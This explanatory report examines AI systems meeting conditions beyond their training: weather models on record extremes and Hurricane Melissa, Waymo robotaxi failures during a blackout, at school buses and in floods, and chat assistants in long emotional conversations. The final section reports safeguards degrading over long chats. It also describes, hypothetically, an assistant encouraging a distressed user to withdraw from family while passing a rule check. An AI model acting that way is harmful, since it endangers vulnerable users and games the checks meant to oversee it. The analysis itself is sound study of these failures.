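Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast at the time. Across all of 2020, every AI model beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and Fuxi also beat it on temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest for forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days. The result was the same for 2018. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the temperatures in the 2020 comparison, so they hardly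 affected the annual average.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. They forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft limit near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES also underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but by far less. Its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

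HRES has a finer grid than the AI models, which could account for some of its advantage, especially on wind. The researchers also had to grade HRES and the AI models against slightly different reconstructions of the weather. HRES still did better on the records when they used the same reconstruction to grade it and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for daily forecasting.

### The forecaster's dilemma

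Comparing forecasts only on extreme outcomes can be unfair to good ones. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show why with a simple example in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Suppose tomorrow's weather is Y = μ + noise, where μ is the part a forecaster can know. Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise accounts for two-thirds of that variance. The best possible forecast is μ. An "extremist" forecaster, who also knows μ, always announces μ + 2.5.

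Over all days, the best forecast has an average error of 0.64 and the extremist's has 2.51. But on the 5% of days with the highest outcomes, the best forecast has an average error of 1.35 and the extremist's is lower, at 1.16. Very high outcomes usually occur when the noise is also high, and no one can forecast the noise. If forecasters expect the public to judge them only after disasters, they have a reason to predict disaster every time.

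In the same example, even the best forecast's shortfall grows linearly with how extreme the outcome is. Among days when the outcome is y, the best forecast averages y/3, so it falls short by 1.33 when y is 2 and by 2 when y is 3. The linear growth in the AI models' errors therefore does not prove by itself that they have a built-in limit. The comparison with HRES, whose errors grew much less, is better evidence of one.

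Zhang and colleagues took precautions against the dilemma. They reported errors over all days, which would have exposed a model that exaggerated everything. They also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those in which both HRES and the adapted GraphCast predicted a record. A well-calibrated forecast has no systematic error across cases selected this way. HRES was still more accurate. However, this check leaves out the records that GraphCast failed to predict, which are the failures that matter most for warnings.

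In another check, the researchers raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts and counted both missed records and false alarms. HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records detected, at every lead time and for every type of record. Raising or lowering GraphCast's forecasts would therefore not have closed the gap with HRES.

### Hurricane Melissa

The strongest evidence for AI forecasts of extreme storms comes from the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with 185 mph winds, tying the record for an Atlantic hurricane at landfall.

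Five days earlier it had been a tropical storm with winds of about 45 mph. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) was already forecasting that it would reach Category 4 over western Jamaica (Reinhart, *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*). The NHC went on to give almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, the first time it had predicted Category 5 for a storm still in Category 1 (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*).

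The forecasters had help from an AI model made by Google DeepMind. The company's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and nearly 100% three days ahead. According to Reinhart's figures, it forecast Melissa's path better than any other individual model. For intensity forecasts up to four days ahead, the NHC's human forecasters had smaller errors than every model.

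Other models did much worse. *Hurricane Melissa*, by Magnusson and Prates, describes the results at ECMWF, which runs a physics-based ensemble and an AI ensemble, each a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Some members of the physics-based ensemble predicted the hurricane's rapid strengthening, though none predicted the pressures below 900 hPa that observers estimated. The AI ensemble missed the rapid strengthening altogether.

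Melissa alone is weak evidence about any model. It became the season's famous storm because it grew so strong, and judging models by storms picked for their strength favors models that overpredict it, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicted Category 5 for every storm would have been right about Melissa but badly wrong about Jerry, a storm earlier that month that stayed weaker than the NHC had predicted.

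The season as a whole is a fairer test. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the models with the NHC's own forecasts for the Atlantic. DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the NHC on the storms' paths up to three days ahead. It was also the best model on intensity, where it was about level with the NHC at most lead times. ECMWF's physics-based global model had little or no skill on intensity, so a model can contain the physical equations and still predict intensity poorly. The human forecasters detected more episodes of rapid intensification, the most dangerous cases, than any model in the comparison.

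Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model had forecast storm intensity in the Atlantic and Pacific about as well as the NHC, although a method that combines several models did better than both.

### Was Melissa outside the training regime?

DeepMind's success probably doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because the model's training data probably included storms similar to Melissa. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* lists earlier Atlantic hurricanes that were at least as strong by pressure or wind speed. Melissa's lowest pressure was 892 hPa, while Gilbert's fell to 888 hPa in 1988 and Wilma's to 882 hPa in 2005. Melissa's peak winds of 190 mph equalled those of Allen in 1980.

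The model's developers had also made a special effort to include such storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), they trained it on global weather and on IBTrACS, a database of nearly 5,000 historical cyclones compiled by experts. According to the published reviews of Alet's *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the developers combined the two by turning each storm's record into maps, one giving the probability that a cyclone is present at each point and others giving its properties, such as wind speed. The network learned to predict these maps together with the rest of the atmosphere.

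The database matters because ERA5's coarse grid makes strong storms look weaker than they were. A model trained only on ERA5 learns from a weakened version of Wilma, whereas DeepMind's model also learned from experts' estimates of the storm's actual winds. ECMWF's AI model did not have this advantage in 2025. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the AI model forecast the paths of storms better than ECMWF's physics-based model that season but showed no skill in forecasting their intensity.

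The training data therefore contained some storms like Melissa, but few. Forecasting it well was impressive and mattered to people in Jamaica, but it was more like what the Full networks did in Sun and colleagues' experiment than what the noTC networks failed to do. Finding out whether DeepMind's model can extrapolate would require retraining it without Category 3–5 cyclones. The company released its code and trained models in August 2026, which should make such tests easier.

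### Better locations, weaker winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct reply to the pessimistic studies. It points out that much of the earlier evidence comes from models that give a single forecast, whereas newer ones produce an ensemble. The paper compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN, for storms in 2025. The FGN forecasts came from the company's general weather model, not the specialized cyclone model that the NHC used.

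Slightly spreading out each ensemble member's predicted position for a storm gives a smooth map of probability density. The forecast's score is the negative logarithm of the density where the storm really was, so lower is better. FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that the models tracked well enough to compare. Its average score was 12.13, against 13.06. The difference of 0.93 means that FGN typically gave the true position about two and a half times as much probability density.

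FGN also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A warning based on such an AI forecast could reach the right town but understate the storm's strength.

AI models don't always do better, even on location. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in *TCBench* (2026), another cyclone benchmark, an American physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles. The two studies used different models, seasons and scores, so their rankings don't directly conflict.

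A model can underestimate a storm's winds even when the storm lies within its training regime. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the intensities in FGN's forecasts resembled those in ERA5, its original training data, even though its developers had later adjusted the model using more recent weather data in which storms are stronger. FGN may still be reproducing the weak storms in ERA5.

The training method can also make forecast storms too weak. Many AI models learn by minimising the squared error of a single forecast, which rewards predicting the average of all likely outcomes. If the wind at some place is equally likely to be 20 or 60 metres per second, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40, although the wind will not be 40. Uncertainty grows with time, so training a model on several steps in a row may increase this averaging. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies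 in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a model trained this way forecast cyclone paths well but made the cyclones far too weak. A version without multi-step training kept most of the accuracy on paths and matched ECMWF's physics-based model on intensity.

This objection does not undermine Sun and colleagues' conclusion, because they trained all 25 networks in the same way and varied only the data. It applies more to Zhang and colleagues' study. All three of their AI models give single forecasts, so smoothing may explain part of the models' shortfall on record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues did not test any ensemble models, but they expect similar trouble with unprecedented weather because these models learn from the same history.

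### What would warn a forecaster

The most obvious warning sign is a storm far outside the historical record. When Sun and colleagues started forecasts from storms already below 988 hPa, the pressure was lower than any tropical pressure in the noTC training data, and a simple check against that data would have caught this. The check would have to compare tropical storms only with other tropical storms, because mid-latitude storms in the same data had equally low pressures. It would also have to include every tropical ocean, because a check against Atlantic storms alone would have flagged strong hurricanes that the noNA networks could forecast reasonably well.

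Such a check can come too late. In the forecasts started a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the input looked ordinary, and so did the output, because the network rarely predicted anything far outside its training range. The alarm would have gone off about a day later, when the real storm passed the limit. Until then, the forecaster's only clue would have been a forecast that levelled off close to the lowest pressure in the training data, and some real storms level off there too.

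ECMWF's AI ensemble completely missed Melissa's intensification. A check that measures a storm's distance from the record would not have flagged this failure either, because Melissa's wind and pressure had precedents.

Disagreement with a physics-based model would have been a better warning sign in that case. Some members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble showed Melissa strengthening rapidly when its AI ensemble didn't, which was a good reason to look closer. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to make errors on the same records, so the second model has to be physics-based. Three AI models that agree on a moderate heatwave may all be wrong for the same reason. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge the range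 of possible outcomes.

When two models disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is right. DeepMind reports that traditional models shifted between a weak Melissa over Haiti and a stronger one heading for Jamaica, while its own model confidently predicted the stronger storm heading for Jamaica. A forecaster who always trusted the physics-based models over the machine learning model would have discounted the better forecast. Both kinds of model can also fail together, as when none of ECMWF's forecasts predicted a pressure as low as Melissa's. Even ECMWF's estimate of the storm's current pressure was off by about 60 hPa after it had strengthened, and an error in the starting conditions can cause errors in any model that uses them.

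Scores can reveal a model's weaknesses to forecasters before the season starts if someone computes them near cyclones. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a global score mostly measures how well a model forecasts other weather. In Chalumeau and colleagues' tests on storms from 2021–2023, GenCast's advantage over another AI model, FourCastNet 3, was about 1% globally and 3–5% near cyclones. But GenCast had the larger error in peak wind at short lead times, so even a score computed near storms can hide errors in the quantity that matters most. To reveal the weakness in Sun and colleagues' noTC networks, scores would also have had to separate storms by strength, because those networks did well on Category 1 and 2 storms.

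Such a score requires records of strong storms, and there are none for a storm stronger than any observed. Developers of a weather model could instead repeat the removal experiment on their own system by withholding the strongest storms, retraining, and checking whether forecasts level off near the strength of the strongest storm left. For FourCastNet, training five such networks took about 140 days on a single graphics processor, or five weeks on four. Forecasters could use the result to judge whether to trust the model when it predicts that a growing storm is about to stop strengthening, though they still wouldn't know the model's error on a storm stronger than Wilma.

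## Robotaxis in a blackout, at school buses and on a flooded road

A robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, has to act within seconds on its own interpretation of the street, whereas a forecaster can ignore a weather model they distrust. Robotaxi makers therefore build in fallbacks, such as stopping or asking a person for help, for situations the car cannot handle.

Between September 2025 and April 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, broke some basic requirements of driving by blocking streets during a blackout, passing stopped school buses and entering a flooded road. There is no sign of an attacker in any of these cases, but it is harder to say whether drift caused them.

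### Where a robotaxi may drive

Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving itself, but only in restricted areas or conditions, and should be able to make a safe stop on its own when something fails.

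Those areas and conditions are the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might include city streets in light rain but exclude freeways and snow. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves an ODD for each company and publishes a description of it.

An ODD is a decision that a company writes down and a regulator can check, while a training regime depends on the data and has a blurred edge. A careful company keeps its ODD inside the training regime, but writing the ODD down doesn't guarantee this. Waymo's ODD included San Francisco streets whether or not their traffic lights had power.

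### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers at a dark light should stop and then take turns, as they would at a four-way stop. A robotaxi should also avoid blocking traffic and emergency vehicles.

Waymo's cars mostly met the first requirement. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer.

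Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first lights failed at about noon, and Waymo reported no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The filing doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. One guess is that darkness may have made the cars less certain, since the sun sets just before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December.

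Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which covers cars that cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

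*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with 6 on the Saturday before. A stuck Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not move the cars already stuck.

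These counts probably leave out many incidents, since firefighters and bus drivers had more urgent work than writing reports. The city also concedes that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage. One entry casts doubt on Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon. At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation that had caused the outage found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it.

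Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". That fits the evidence if the remote workers count as part of the system. The cars handled most dark traffic lights correctly, but the remote workers could not keep up with the requests.

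### Why a fallback for one car fails for a fleet

A short calculation shows how this can happen. All the numbers are invented because Waymo's accounts of the blackout do not include the number of requests or the number of staff on duty.

Suppose a company has 800 cars, and each asks for help once every four hours. That makes 200 requests an hour. If each takes a minute to answer on average, ten workers can answer 600 an hour, three times the normal demand. In a textbook queueing model, where requests arrive independently and answer times vary, only about 1 request in 400 has to wait.

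If requests are independent, their hourly number has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14, so a demand of 600 would be 28 standard deviations above the average. An engineer who trusted this figure would conclude that an overload will never happen.

Now the lights go out. Each moving car meets six dark signals an hour and asks about one in four of them, which makes 1.5 requests per car per hour. The whole fleet would make 1,200 requests an hour, twice what the workers can answer. A waiting car meets no new signals, so the queue does not grow for ever. Let N be the number of cars, λ the number of requests each moving car makes per hour, and μ the number of requests the staff can answer per hour. Ignoring random variation, the number of cars waiting after t hours is

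W(t) = (N − μ/λ) · (1 − e^(−λt)).

| Time since the lights failed | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 211 | 21 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 299 | 30 minutes |
| Long run | 400 | 40 minutes |

Half the fleet stops, even though each car is following a procedure that works well on any other day. The assumption that cars would become uncertain independently failed, because one event affected them all at once.

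Growth makes this worse. Random fluctuations partly cancel out in a large fleet, so a company with 3,200 cars could keep ordinary waits just as rare with 26 workers instead of 40, and it would look more efficient. But demand in a blackout rises in proportion to the fleet, so in the same blackout about two-thirds of its cars would get stuck instead of half. San Francisco made the same point in its filing when it asked for emergency plans that scale with the number of cars. Waymo says it set up its confirmation procedure during early deployment and is now adjusting it to its current scale.

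The calculation is optimistic in assuming that waiting cars do not get in one another's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that pictures of the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. He also suspects that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause, though he calls this speculation.

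Smith also objects to the fallback itself. A "minimal risk condition" is the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot finish a trip, and Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. If a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in Level 3, a lower grade of automation. Although a ten-second pause by one car at a junction does little harm, three hundred cars that pause for half an hour can hold up ambulances.

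The blackout also overloaded the first-responder hotline, which was the backup to the fallback. A backup adds little protection if it fails for the same reason as the measure it backs up. According to a summary of a city hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for the hotline's slow answers.

### What Waymo changed, and whether the blackout was drift

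Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. In the invented example, asking about one dark signal in ten instead of one in four would cut demand to 480 requests an hour, which ten workers could handle. Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. If the invented company had stopped sending cars out after 10 minutes instead of 55, it would have had 88 cars to rescue instead of 299.

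An alert that counts requests would miss a disaster in which no requests arrive. Smith points out that if the outage had also brought down wireless networks, the cars could not have received any help. The number of requests would then have fallen, which would have looked like an improvement. An earthquake could bring down those networks. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

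The blackout counts as covariate shift, a form of drift, because dark signals became far more common while the correct response to them stayed the same. But the usual definition describes cases one at a time, and the harm came from so many occurring together. If the same 7,000 dark signals had occurred one by one over a year, the yearly distribution of inputs would have been identical and the workers would barely have noticed. The cars could have scored excellently on a test of 7,000 separate dark junctions without the tester learning anything about how they would perform that evening.

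### School buses: a wrong priority

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to wait until it has finished picking up or dropping off children, who may cross the road in front of it. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school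 bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

Waymo found the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. The media reported an incident in Atlanta on the same date, which prompted an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, near children who were getting off.

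Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to send out a repair outside its normal release schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. The repair stops the software from ranking "don't block the bus" above "stay stopped for the bus". Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

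Waymo had changed its software, while the world had not changed much in September apart from the start of the school year. For the system as a whole, the problem was therefore a wrong priority rather than drift. But for the feature that keeps cars from blocking buses, it looked a lot like drift. That feature takes the predictions as its input, and when their distribution suddenly changed, it began to fail even though nobody had touched it. Google's changes to its search engine may have affected its flu estimates in a similar way.

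The recall report doesn't specify which of these parts were learned from data and which were written by hand. Developers often train the part that predicts what other road users will do, but a hand-written ranking of priorities would produce the same error if it relied on wrong predictions.

### After the school bus repair

Waymo believed the update had meaningfully improved performance, according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). School officials in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school times. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service.

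The violations continued, and the best-documented one happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

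This differs from the failure in the recall report. The car had stayed where it was, and a person gave it the wrong answer. During the blackout the remote workers answered too slowly, and here one answered wrongly. Asking a person improves safety only when that person is more likely to be right than the car is, and a worker looking at a video feed from another state may not be. (Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so the mistake is not peculiar to robotaxis.)

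In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

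Neither statement establishes how well the repair worked. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo completed the repair, and NHTSA opened its query nearly a year later. If NHTSA counted incidents throughout that year, most of them could have occurred after the repair even if the weekly rate had halved. The count does show that the repair did not end the violations. Waymo's figure depends on somebody noticing each violation and pursuing a citation, and it is also affected by schools closing for the summer. The number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be much more informative. NHTSA has reached no conclusion, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account.

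The most useful early signal was the share of stopped buses that the cars passed, broken down by software version. Waymo's monitoring detected an increase within weeks of the release. But a monitor that relies on the car's own records could miss a case like the one in January, where the record would show that a worker had confirmed the bus had no active signals. Exterior cameras on the bus, which the Austin bus had, provide an independent check.

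### Into the water in San Antonio

A car should not enter water it cannot safely cross. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. CarScoops reported that the flood swept it into a creek.

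The recall covered 3,791 vehicles made from March 2022 onwards, with two generations of the driving software. Since every driverless car of the past four years shared the defect, the behaviour had probably been there for a long time and few cars had met a deep flood on a fast road. The school bus problem, by contrast, was a mistake in one recent release.

The car detected the danger on the flooded road but responded wrongly. This differs from the usual failure under covariate shift, in which a model misreads an unfamiliar input. The case otherwise looks like covariate shift, because floods are rare and the right response to one does not change.

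Waymo did not fill in the form's space for the cause of the defect, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers wrote the cars' response as a rule or the system learned it from examples. If engineers wrote a rule that cars on fast roads should slow down for water, the rule was wrong from the start and the storm exposed it. There would have been some reason for such a rule, since a sudden stop on a fast road is also dangerous. If the system learned its response, the examples may have included many drivers slowing down for large puddles and hardly any turning back from a flood. That would be covariate shift in the part that chooses the response. Either way, nothing had broken, so this is the sort of hazard that engineers are supposed to look for in advance under ISO 21448.

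### Restricting cars in a day, repairing them in months

On the day of the accident, Waymo changed its "approved scope of operation", its term for the ODD, to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. According to the report, these limits are an interim remedy and Waymo is developing the final one.

Restricting where and when a car may drive is quick because it changes the operational distribution Q, whereas retraining changes the model. A car barred from a certain road in heavy rain drives as before everywhere else, so the evidence from earlier tests still largely applies. The company edits a map or a dispatch rule and sends it to the fleet.

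Retraining takes longer because engineers need examples of flooded roads, which are rare, and somebody has to label which of them a car could have crossed. Engineers must then train the new version and test it on floods and everything else, because a change that improves driving in one situation can worsen it in another. For example, an update to how the cars predicted other road users made them pass school buses. Engineers can rewrite a rule by hand without retraining, but they still have to test the change.

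Waymo's recent recalls show the difference in speed.

| Problem | Restriction | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | None | Decided on 30 October 2025, complete on 17 November |
| Floods on faster roads | 20 April 2026, the day of the accident | No final remedy announced by early December 2026, as far as public records show |
| Construction zones on freeways | In place by 25 May 2026 | Began on 16 June 2026 |

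The third row concerns cars that entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The software could fail to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June, nine days after it started releasing the new software.

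In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported that the California DMV had by then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A regulator can restrict a company's ODD in this way even if it can't inspect or rewrite the company's software.

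Outsiders can judge an ODD only if they know what it covers. In its January filing, Waymo opposed a requirement to disclose every later change to its ODD, arguing that the DMV already publishes ODD descriptions. It also argued that established operators shouldn't have to make a new 30-day attestation to the commission each time they change their ODD.

### Floods after the restriction

The interim remedy failed its first big test within a month, when storms flooded streets in Atlanta on 20 May 2026 and an empty Waymo car got stuck. AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, also reported that a Waymo carrying one of its staff, Rachael Knudsen, got stuck three times. A customer service agent had to reverse the car out of a flooded car park. The car then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although other cars were getting through in the lane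 beside it.

Waymo told the newspaper that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts are only one of the things it monitors. An ODD that excludes floods works only if a person or system detects in time that a flood is coming. A burst water main can flood a road without any weather alert, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do in that case.

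Knudsen's account also suggests a problem that the recall report did not describe. The San Antonio car slowed because it had detected water, but a car that enters water at normal speed may not have detected it, or may not have treated it as dangerous. A monitor that counted how often cars detect water and drive on would have flagged the San Antonio car's behaviour, but it would miss any car that never detected the water. Waymo said after the storm that it would work on detecting and avoiding flash floods.

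The company then resorted to suspending service. It had already paused service in San Antonio in late April, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). By 25 May it had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car did stop for the water, but it blocked one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street and made the traffic jam worse, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). A passenger elsewhere in the city said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach customer support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once, which would be the same problem as in the blackout.

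One cannot conclude that Waymo's repairs turned one failure into another, because the flood recall concerned faster roads and the cars may always have stopped for water on slower streets. But a car that stops whenever it detects water will rarely be flooded and will often block the road, so a good specification has to define how much of each is acceptable.

Waymo had tracked that storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but it did not pause the service until about 11 am, after cars had stalled. The following Monday, with more rain and unusually high tides forecast, it paused its San Francisco service in advance, Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) reported. An early pause works even if the cars cannot recognise a flood, but it depends on a forecast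 and leaves passengers without a robotaxi on days when the streets may stay dry.

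## Chat assistants in long and emotional conversations

Waymo's cars got into trouble when conditions on the street changed. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT can reach unfamiliar conditions just by carrying on a conversation. The language model behind it receives more than the latest message, because its input at message k is the whole conversation so far,

H_k = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, u_k),

where each u is a message from the user and each a is one of the model's own replies. Short exchanges are common in training, so every further message can move the input away from what the training covered. The model also wrote about half of those messages. Like an AI weather model, which takes its last forecast as its next input, it can carry its own mistakes forward.

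The change in inputs over a long conversation is covariate shift, since a reply that would be wrong at the start, such as encouraging a user to cut off their friends, is still wrong two hundred messages later. For a filter that checks one message at a time, the change resembles concept drift, because the correct label for a message can depend on earlier messages. A question about finding a new home for a dog is ordinary by itself, but it may be a warning sign from someone who has mentioned suicide.

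The users who matter here are not trying to get around any safeguard. They want a working database query, or somebody to talk to.

### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards hold up best in short, ordinary exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Some of what the model learned in safety training can "degrade" as a conversation grows. The model might respond to a first mention of suicide with a hotline number, as intended, yet much later in the same conversation give a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

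OpenAI's statement is narrower than many retellings of it. It concerns people in mental or emotional distress and behaviour the model learned in training, and it gives no failure rate or conversation length at which failures begin. OpenAI separately reported that its classifiers, the programs that block forbidden content, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

Such conversations are rare, but they involve many people because ChatGPT is so widely used. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Even if all of their conversations went badly, an average score over all conversations would barely change.

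OpenAI has since announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. In October 2025 it reported that it had trained its model, with help from mental health experts, to recognise distress and calm a conversation down, and had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. According to The Decoder, the share of suicide-related replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer, harder conversations above 95%.

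OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up gradually. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to a later one for a limited time. The paper reports that in long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

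These figures are hard to interpret without the starting scores. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The starting score can't have been 95%, so the May test was probably much harder than the October one, and OpenAI does describe the May test as a set of challenging cases. The October figure of 95% is therefore weak evidence of how the model handled the hardest long conversations.

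### A specification written in prose

Companies write many of their requirements for an assistant as prose that calls for judgement, so these are harder to check than a requirement like including a hotline number.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a code of conduct for chat assistants, written after consulting psychologists and people who work on user safety. One rule forbids a model to invent personal facts, such as having a body or a home, and most people would apply it the same way. Another forbids going along with users' claims when they are wrong or questionable, but careful readers can disagree about what is questionable. The rules are also defaults that an informed adult may override by asking for role-play, so the same sentence can break the code in one conversation and comply with it in another.

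Rules that are easy to check could replace the prose, but a model can follow such rules without doing what the prose intended. For example, a model that put a hotline number in every reply would pass a check for the number even if it also encouraged the user to withdraw from their family.

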